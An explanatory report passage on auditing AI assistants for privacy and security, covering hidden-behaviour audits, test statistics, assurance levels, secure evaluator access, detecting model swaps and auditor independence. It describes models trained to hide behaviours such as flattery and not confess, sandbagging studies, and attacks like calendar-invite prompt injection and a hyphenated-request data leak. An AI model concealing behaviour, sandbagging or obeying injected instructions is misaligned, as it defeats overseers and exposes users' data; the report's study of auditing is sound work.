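Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the versions not to confess. The agent investigated each version with different sets of tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

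The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of texts for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit. On versions with stronger training against confessing, they lowered its success rate by three to four percentage points on average, partly because the agent followed false leads.

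The result shows that access does little for an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have made better use of the internal data. The tool that performed best required the tester to make the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which consumer products don't normally allow. An auditor could reasonably ask a developer for this kind of access before asking for the weights.

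Even extensive access to a model doesn't guarantee that an auditor will assess it correctly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), testers who could inspect the internals of five models classified one correctly. They classified two correctly once they could also train the models.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no leak of personal data. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any leak rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving

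(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.001, so the upper limit is about 0.1%. If people have ten million conversations a day with the chatbot, up to 10,000 of them could contain a leak every day. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test can't distinguish between these cases.

If n tests find no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n. To confirm a limit of one leak in 10,000, an auditor therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests. A test on 10,000 emails couldn't confirm it even with no leaks, because the upper limit would be three in 10,000. Showing that a chatbot with ten million conversations a day leaks less than once a day would take about 30 million clean tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

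The calculation is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the auditor recognises every leak. It also gives only an average over all users. If 1% of conversations involve a connected inbox, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. If those 30 tests show no leaks, the upper limit for inbox conversations is about 9.5%, so the assistant could still be leaking mail in nearly one in ten of them. An auditor who cares about inboxes should test them separately, with a sample large enough to give a useful limit.

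The limit doesn't hold against an attacker, because it describes how often ordinary conversations go wrong, and an attacker doesn't pick conversations at random. Suppose a chatbot gives out private addresses only when someone puts hyphens between the letters of the request. Hardly anyone writes like that, so the leak rate for ordinary users would be close to zero. A set of 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the leak, and running more would do little to reveal it. But an attacker who discovered the trick could get addresses nearly every time, and could post the method online for others to use.

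Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For random failures, it is fairly reasonable to assume that tests resemble real use, and an auditor can improve the match by sampling from real conversations. No comparable assumption holds for attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever the auditor didn't test, so random sampling can't replace adaptive testing.

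### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test by measuring the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, rather than recording whether it did. A prompt that looks harmless may cause a failure once in a million attempts, and knowing that probability helps the auditor even if they never see a failure.

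They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If Q is the probability for the riskiest prompt expected among n, then −ln Q shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to larger values of n.

For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts reveals an address with a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, where the riskiest prompt would reveal the address about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with no visible leaks would not have revealed this risk.

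The researchers tried the method on Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is precise enough to warn a developer, but not to certify that a chatbot stays under a set limit.

Applying the method to personal data would require output probabilities or very many repeated attempts, so better access would again reduce the number of tests. Even with better access, the method would not account for attackers who change their prompts after failing. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt.

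### The four AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence the finished audit supports. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
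|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for weeks or a few months, with black-box access, output probabilities and a limited set of internal information | Most of what the company says | Already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
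| AAL-3, high | All systems and practices, for years, with white-box access, the training data and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a way to cheat that is unknown to the designers of the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

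The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on heavy investment starting soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues said AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They also estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

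The access an auditor needs depends on the privacy claim. At AAL-1, the auditor can test for memorisation fairly thoroughly, because they can see output probabilities and switch off the filters, but they can't look up an unfamiliar phone number in the training data. At AAL-2, the company provides parts of that data. If the auditor planted a chat in an opted-out account and didn't find it in those parts, it might still be in the parts the company hadn't provided, so only AAL-3 could support a claim that the chat was absent.

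Deletion is harder to check at the lowest level. An AAL-1 auditor would read the retention policy, speak to a few staff and largely accept their account. An AAL-2 auditor could search a sample of the data stores and would find deleted chats that the company had carelessly left there. At AAL-3, the auditor could look in any store and keep checking for years, which should expose most attempts to hide something. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch a determined company that keeps a secret copy and tampers with the records. Under the minimum that Brundage and colleagues recommend, users would still rely mostly on the company's word that their deleted chats are gone.

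## How can access be kept safe, and the audited model matched to the one in use?

Both the developer and the auditor need protection, because an auditor who can search every data store can also leak the data, and a developer that watches the auditor work can learn how to pass the next test. The auditor also has to examine the model that people are actually using, since an audit of a different model is of little use to them.

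### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this conflict a "mutual privacy problem" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. It arises when the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. Developers want to protect their weights, designs, training data and details of their safeguards, while evaluators want to protect their test questions and sometimes their methods and scoring. But a developer may want to watch the evaluation to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and handles secrets carefully.

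Some Volkswagen cars had software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, an AI developer wouldn't need software like this, because it usually knows when a test is happening and still controls the model. In a deletion audit, a developer that learned which phrase the auditors had planted could erase the chats containing it and keep everyone else's.

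Outside evaluators commonly test models through an interface run by the developer, who could record their questions. For this reason, the ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 model on the reasoning benchmark's "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private ones.

Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. After an outside group tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the group find more if it had known more about the group's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could get much of the same benefit by giving evaluators more access and information. Secret tests are also harder for the public to criticise, though an auditor could publish the questions afterwards and write new ones for the next audit.

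A privacy audit also affects users, who have no say in the arrangement between auditor and developer. An auditor tracing real deletion requests could end up reading the man's bank letter. To avoid this, the auditor can usually work from account numbers and dates, and open a conversation only when the records don't match.

### RUSI's list of risks

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven risks of giving outsiders access to AI models: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. In one of their examples, Meta gave its LLaMA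 model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They rate permission to change a model's weights as the most dangerous, and ordinary querying and access to test results as the least. The ratings are "indicative", based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. Most of the recommended controls are familiar from other security work, such as login details that expire automatically, workspaces that block file exports, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data.

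For privacy audits, the framework covers access to training data but has no category for users' stored conversations, and it leaves out access by regulators. Some controls also solve one half of the mutual privacy problem but make the other half worse. For example, a developer that logs the evaluator's sessions and reviews the pattern of queries may detect theft, but it also sees the evaluator's tests.

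### Five ways to protect secrets

| Remedy | What it hides, and from whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room with confidentiality terms | The developer's secrets, from everyone outside the room | The secrets, to the auditors inside; what they read, to the developer |
| Restricted interface | Weights and raw records, from the auditor | The tests, to the developer |
| Secure hardware | Weights, from the auditor; tests, from the developer | Potentially both, if someone breaks the hardware |
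| Encrypted computation | The text sent in, from whoever does the computing | The timing of requests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, from whoever checks the proof | The tests, to the developer, in the audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed |

**Reading rooms.** Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This works for a model of any size, because nobody has to run the model differently, and the main costs are travel and staff time. It suits material such as the code that deletes chats. But the auditors can't forget what they have read, and the company may later use the confidentiality terms to contest what they publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for this arrangement. The auditor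 would then need a way to check that the summary hadn't left out a record that revealed a problem.

Through a restricted interface, an auditor can send a query and receive only the answer, such as the number of stored chats that contain a phrase. This takes little extra computing, and companies already let outsiders test their full-size commercial models through ordinary interfaces. But under one proposal that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the developer has to read and approve all of the auditor's code, so the developer would see the accordion phrase before the search began.

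**Secure hardware.** A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to run tests in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The enclave starts a published program. The chip signs a fingerprint of that program (a short code that would change if anyone altered it), so both sides can check what is running.
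2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the overall result.
4. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the result to fingerprints of the model and the tests.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and produced fewer than two tokens a second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip normally used for AI. This made it about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

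Everyone still has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. In a deletion audit, an enclave could search for the accordion phrase without revealing it to the company. But it could search only the files the company put in, so it would miss an old export on an engineer's laptop.

**Encrypted computation.** Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could answer an auditor's questions without being able to read them, which would make it much harder to recognise a test. But the method is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, which runs an 8-billion-parameter model this way. On a 128-token input, about 100 words, Themis was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds. That is still about six minutes on a high-end GPU,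 far too slow for the 30,000 tests an auditor would need to confirm a leak rate of one in 10,000.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could publish a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of its model, and attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve has worked on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as in the enclave and encryption prototypes.

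FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. By default, each proof covers only one token, and a less strict option covers a whole reply. The system proves the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of text, the simplified version's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. The proofs would apply to what users receive only if the company served them the simplified version.

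Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about six cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is suited to open-weight models.

### Checking an agent without reading the user's text

Some companies may want an outside service to check each action an assistant is about to take. To judge whether an email is safe to send, the service may need the user's instructions, the draft and the earlier messages, so the safety check becomes a privacy risk. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy called SealCall in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*.

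A program the user controls converts the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The outside service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns the similarity scores, which it can't read. The user's program decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one exceeds a set limit.

SealCall achieved an F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 actions from public datasets. A score of 1 would mean that it caught every unsafe action and raised no false alarms. At the same setting, it wrongly blocked about 11% of safe actions. Each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, fast enough to run before an assistant sends an email. Encryption didn't change any decision in the 760 records the researchers checked.

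SealCall's detection was weaker than its encryption. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same data, and its encrypted version also ran faster. SealCall was unreliable when only the user's permission changed, which matters for catching mistakes such as an assistant sending the right file to the wrong customer. Luo and colleagues built 80 sets of four cases that kept the proposed action the same and varied details such as the permitted recipient or purpose. SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any set.

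SealCall also assumes that the service follows the agreed procedure, since a dishonest service could return an encrypted false score. SealCall checks single actions against examples of unsafe ones, so it could support an audit by monitoring an agent between visits, but it couldn't establish whether the company keeps its promises.

### Is it the same model?

A developer could let an auditor test a cautious model and then offer users a more helpful one that leaks more. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial motive for this, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Companies that host other developers' models have a motive to switch models too, because they can save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. *Auditing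 Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a provider can make detection harder by switching models for only some requests, chosen at random.

Outsiders can look for a switch statistically. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies ran their own copy of the advertised model and measured how surprising it found each reply from the service. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For a whole reply, they calculated

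z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

A reply from the advertised model should usually have a z near zero, and a z above 3 is suspicious. Services that run the advertised model also differ in settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers therefore adjusted for one overall setting before counting suspicious replies, and flagged a service only if it had more of them than a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

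In tests on 26 honest services, the method wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In test mixtures where another model wrote 10% of the replies, the method used 200 requests and detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents. In one combination, however, the method never detected the previous release of the same model when it wrote 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them. This gap is worrying for security because an older release may be easier to hijack.

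The test requires the advertised model's weights, so the public can use it only on open-weight models. It is also designed not to flag added standing instructions, which it treats as a legitimate difference. This is sensible for checking whether customers got the model they paid for, but it is a limitation for a privacy audit because new instructions could change what the assistant reveals.

Providers can make it easier to check which model is in use. *TOPLOC* describes fingerprints of a model's internal activations, which take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, the fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But as Solberg notes, whoever checks the fingerprints needs a copy of the model.

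Attestation gives ordinary users more direct evidence. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that answers users compares its model's fingerprint with the one in the published audit record and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to that model and its audit result, so users can check the match without the weights. This is useful only if the user's app verifies the statement, and only for the parts of the system that the fingerprints cover. If the fingerprints leave out the instructions, filters or tools, a company can change those freely.

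The same design starts each session in a fresh enclave with no permanent storage, so the enclave couldn't keep old chats. But this conflicts with features many users want, such as chat history and memory. A company that offers those features has to store the chats somewhere else, and an auditor would have to check that store separately.

### When results expire

Even if a company doesn't secretly swap the model, ordinary updates can make an audit out of date. Suppose an assistant passes its tests in March and the developer connects it to users' calendars in April. The model's weights are the same, but anyone who can send a user an invitation can now plant an instruction to the assistant in the invitation.

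Brundage and colleagues would have auditors reassess slow-changing matters, such as management, at regular intervals and carry out extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes quickly. For privacy and security, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Change | Findings in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including further training | Memorisation; resistance to planted instructions | Repeat both sets of tests |
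| New instructions or filters | How easily users can extract personal data | Attack the finished product again |
| New tool or wider permissions | What a hijacked assistant could reach | Test the new tool and its limits |
| New data store, contractor or retention rule | Deletion; staff access | Trace test chats through the new arrangement |
| Serious incident | The control that failed, and similar ones | Find the cause and retest |

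Repeating only the affected tests keeps the cost manageable, since few companies would pay several hundred thousand dollars for a full audit after each update. But a fingerprint can't show which updates matter, because it changes whether a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions or removes a privacy rule. If the developer alone decides which updates need retesting, it can call a change minor to avoid the tests. The auditor should therefore be told of every change and set the rules for retesting in advance.

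Between audits, software can compare the live system's fingerprints with those of the audited one, try new prompt injections on test accounts, check that deletion jobs finish on time, and look for gaps in the access logs. It is less able to determine whether an employee had a good reason to open a chat, or whether staff have started copying data to an unlisted location, so auditors still need to return and interview people.

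The auditor should keep changing the test accounts and phrases, because a developer that sees the same ones every week can learn to treat them differently. Monitoring could also create another copy of users' conversations on the auditor's computers. To prevent that, the developer should send the auditor only counts, dates and fingerprints, and the auditor should ask to see a conversation only when those are inconsistent.

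## Who could carry out the audits, and who would pay for them?

No existing kind of organisation has everything a privacy and security audit needs. The auditor has to attack an assistant as skilfully as a criminal would and trace a deleted chat through a company's backups. The auditor should also be able to demand records the company would rather withhold, and to publish a bad result without losing future work.

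| Candidate | Skills | Power and access | Independence | Capacity | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Testing models, especially for cyber risks | Access mostly by agreement | No fees from companies, but exposed to politics | Specialist staff with many other duties | Security |
| Data protection authorities | Privacy law and company records | In Europe, can compel access to both data and premises | High | Stretched across the whole economy | Privacy, including the security of personal data |
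| Non-profit evaluators | Behaviour of models and agents | Access by agreement | Depends on funders, and on companies for access | Small | Security; tests for memorisation |
| Accounting and testing firms | Sampling records and checking controls | Access by contract | The client pays, under professional rules | Many staff, few AI specialists | The records side of both |
| Security companies | Break-ins, prompt injection, mock thefts | Access by contract | The client pays | Limited by scarce experts | Security |
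| Academics | Memorisation and new attacks | Mostly public products and open models | High, unless a company funds them | Small and irregular | Research on both |
| Think tanks | Policies and public promises | Public documents | Depends on donors | Small | Comparing what companies promise |

### What each candidate could do

A data protection authority in Europe has the strongest legal position. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, it can order a company to hand over information, enter its premises and examine its equipment. It could therefore carry out a deletion audit against the company's wishes, which a private auditor can't. But it also supervises hospitals, shops and schools, and its staff may have no experience of fine-tuning a model to test whether an "unlearned" address reappears in its output, even if they are excellent at reading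 retention policies.

The United States has no equivalent federal authority. The nearest thing is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers about privacy. In September 2026, President Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

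Government AI institutes tend to have more technical skill but less power. As of May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models by agreement. Either institute could run a good prompt-injection test, but both concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, and neither is an obvious choice for checking whether a contractor can read a user's bank letter.

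Accountants know how to sample a year of access logs, but most would need a partner to test the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one such partnership, between the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company with its own certification for AI agents. Their joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the growth of this market.

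Security companies are the natural choice for mock thefts and attacks on a finished product. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce know more about how models behave. Academics did much of the work on memorisation, and they can usually publish what they find. But a university group can't easily commit to repeating an audit after every update, and it seldom has more access than a customer. Think tanks can compare companies' promises, which is a useful first step in an audit but can't show whether the companies keep them.

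For privacy, it would probably be most practical for a data protection authority to order the audit and hire technical specialists to help. For security, a specialist company or institute could lead, with accountants checking the access records. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary range of skills. There may still be too few qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely.

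### The voluntary US review

The US government set up its own review of new models through an executive order of June 2, 2026. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

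Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August and went over it with invited companies on August 4. They then declined to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The review may be less voluntary than it looks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Other developers will have noticed this. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance". In her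 view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

The White House hasn't explained the secrecy, though there is a reasonable case for some of it. A developer that knew the benchmarks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would delay the release. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the government might also help hackers. Companies may also hand over unreleased models more readily if they trust the government to keep quiet.

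These reasons don't justify keeping the rules of the review secret as well. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but points out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. She wants the government to publish what brings a model under review, how long the review can last, the possible outcomes, who gets early access and how a developer can appeal.

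Secrecy also favours the companies that officials have briefed. Semafor reported industry concerns that other firms may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining. De Mooy notes that the Anthropic models were unavailable for nineteen days, and business customers that had built products on them had no published criteria from which to predict this.

De Mooy adds that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If so, the instruction can't have covered all of them, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. But buyers get a one-sided picture if a government publishes its findings on foreign models and not on domestic ones.

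Publishing the framework might not help people much if they are worried about their own chats. The order's benchmarks concern a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model could pose no such threat even if its developer kept every deleted conversation. 高 also reports that officials left open-weight models out of the first round. A company could advertise that its model "completed the government's security review", and users could mistake this for a promise about their data.

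### When the company chooses the auditor

Private auditors are about to get more of this work. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord under which each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this assessment as one of four layers, alongside the controls themselves, an internal team that checks them and a board committee that oversees the whole arrangement. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

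In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for the controls. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and each company will write its own standard.

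The accord's controls mainly concern what models can do, including whether they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems. An auditor could examine all of these controls without checking any records of data deletion.

Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and get a favourable report. Another could commission a much tougher examination, and both would have kept the same commitment. Desai's business would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

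When developers choose and pay their own auditors, the conflict of interest can weaken audits even if nobody takes a bribe or lies. Suppose a developer asks three firms to bid for a privacy audit. Two propose to search the backups, which still contain deleted chats, while the third proposes only to read the retention policy. The third wins because it is cheaper and less likely to find problems, so the other two offer less thorough audits next time.

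An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when the company it audits also pays it for other work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. A harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon went out of business.

### The Gujarat trial

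The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there already had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

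The researchers took 473 factories and left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings, and the auditors knew that this could happen.
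4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors had invented them.

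Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem wasn't just a few dishonest people. The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically spread around their average), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

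The lesson about motives should apply to AI audits too, because an AI auditor who wants to keep a client has the same reason to find no problems as an auditor measuring factory emissions in Gujarat. The remedy is harder to copy, for several reasons.

The first is measurement. Two technicians using the same kind of probe in the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams attacking the same assistant may get very different success rates, depending on their skill and tools. An overseer couldn't fairly punish one team for missing what the other found, but it could check whether the team made all the attempts it reported. Repeat checks would work much better for records. If one auditor reports that a planted phrase is gone from the backups, another can search them for it.

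Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of auditors able to do the job. Gujarat had plenty, but if only four firms can test a leading developer's assistant, and two of them already consult for that developer, only two are left to choose between at random.

Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, so an honest report was dangerous to a heavy polluter. Under the White House accord, an honest report goes to a committee of the company's own board, so it might be just as accurate and still lead to nothing.

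Finally, the researchers tested the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted random assignment but let companies negotiate the fee couldn't count on getting close to the 80% figure.

### Ways to loosen the tie

The simplest change would be to pay auditors from a common fund. Each developer would contribute according to its revenue or number of users, and a body that the developers don't control would choose the auditor and set the fee. This would also spare small developers bills they couldn't afford. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at AAL-2, their second-lowest level of assurance, would cost at least $1 million. At that rate, auditing all six signatories once would cost at least $6 million. That is little for companies of this size, so the shortage of qualified people seems a more serious obstacle than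 the cost.

Governments could pay instead. The auditors would then receive no money from the companies, but their funding would depend on the next budget, and perhaps on whether a minister disliked a result.

Industry may create its own funding pool. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers pay for their own supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks about having such a body test models before release. This could stop a single company from punishing its auditor, but it wouldn't help where the members all want the same thing. For example, six large developers trained on consumers' chats by default in 2025, and a body run by those companies would have little reason to insist on a strict test of the opt-out.

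**An overseer of auditors** would counter the pressure auditors face from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects some of their work and can fine or bar them. A government agency has to approve its standards. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board works against the conflict of interest without removing it.

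Some arithmetic shows how severe the overseer would have to be. Let G be what an auditor gains from a lenient report, q the chance that the overseer re-checks it, and L what the auditor loses if caught. If a re-check always exposes the leniency, honesty pays when

q × L > G

Suppose G is a repeat contract worth $1 million and the overseer re-checks one audit in five. The penalty L then has to exceed $5 million. A modest fine wouldn't be enough, but losing the right to audit might be. Since there are only a handful of leading developers, the overseer could instead re-check part of every audit, which would lower the necessary penalty to about the value of the contract.

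An auditor can lose the right to audit only if someone has granted it. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation at several levels, with endorsements for particular specialties. A register of auditors kept by a state would be simpler. *Going pro?* (2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines whether and how AI assurance should become a profession. Professions usually have qualifications, training and a code of conduct, which could help buyers tell serious auditors from consulting firms that have only relabelled their existing services.

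An accountant's qualification is useful largely because accountants agree on how to do an audit. There is no such agreement on how long to attack an AI assistant before passing it. A general certificate issued now might show little more than that its holder had taken a course, and it could keep out the academics and hackers who find the newest attacks. Endorsements for specific skills seem safer, because sound methods exist for testing extraction with control passages and for sampling access logs, and an examiner could check whether a candidate knows them.

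Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient this year, and a former employee may be reluctant to expose old colleagues. Brundage and colleagues would require a gap between working for a developer and working as an auditor, in both directions. They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for the easiest ones. Long gaps would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because they have worked for the few companies that build them. A rule that only kept people from auditing their own former employer would exclude far fewer.

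Independent testers who have no contract with the company risk being punished for their work. If they open accounts under invented names, attack the filters and try to read another account's chats, they probably break the company's terms of use and may break computer-misuse law. The company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, by the company or in law, not to punish people who test in good faith.

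Brundage and colleagues would make this protection depend on established good practice, and they want to avoid cases where nobody is liable for harm. A sensible version might protect a tester who attacks a second account of their own, stops on reaching a stranger's data and reports the flaw privately, but not one who posts the stranger's address online. The protection wouldn't give anyone access to the company's logs, so it would help testers find leaks visible from outside but do almost nothing to help them check whether data had been deleted.

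### Who has to prove what

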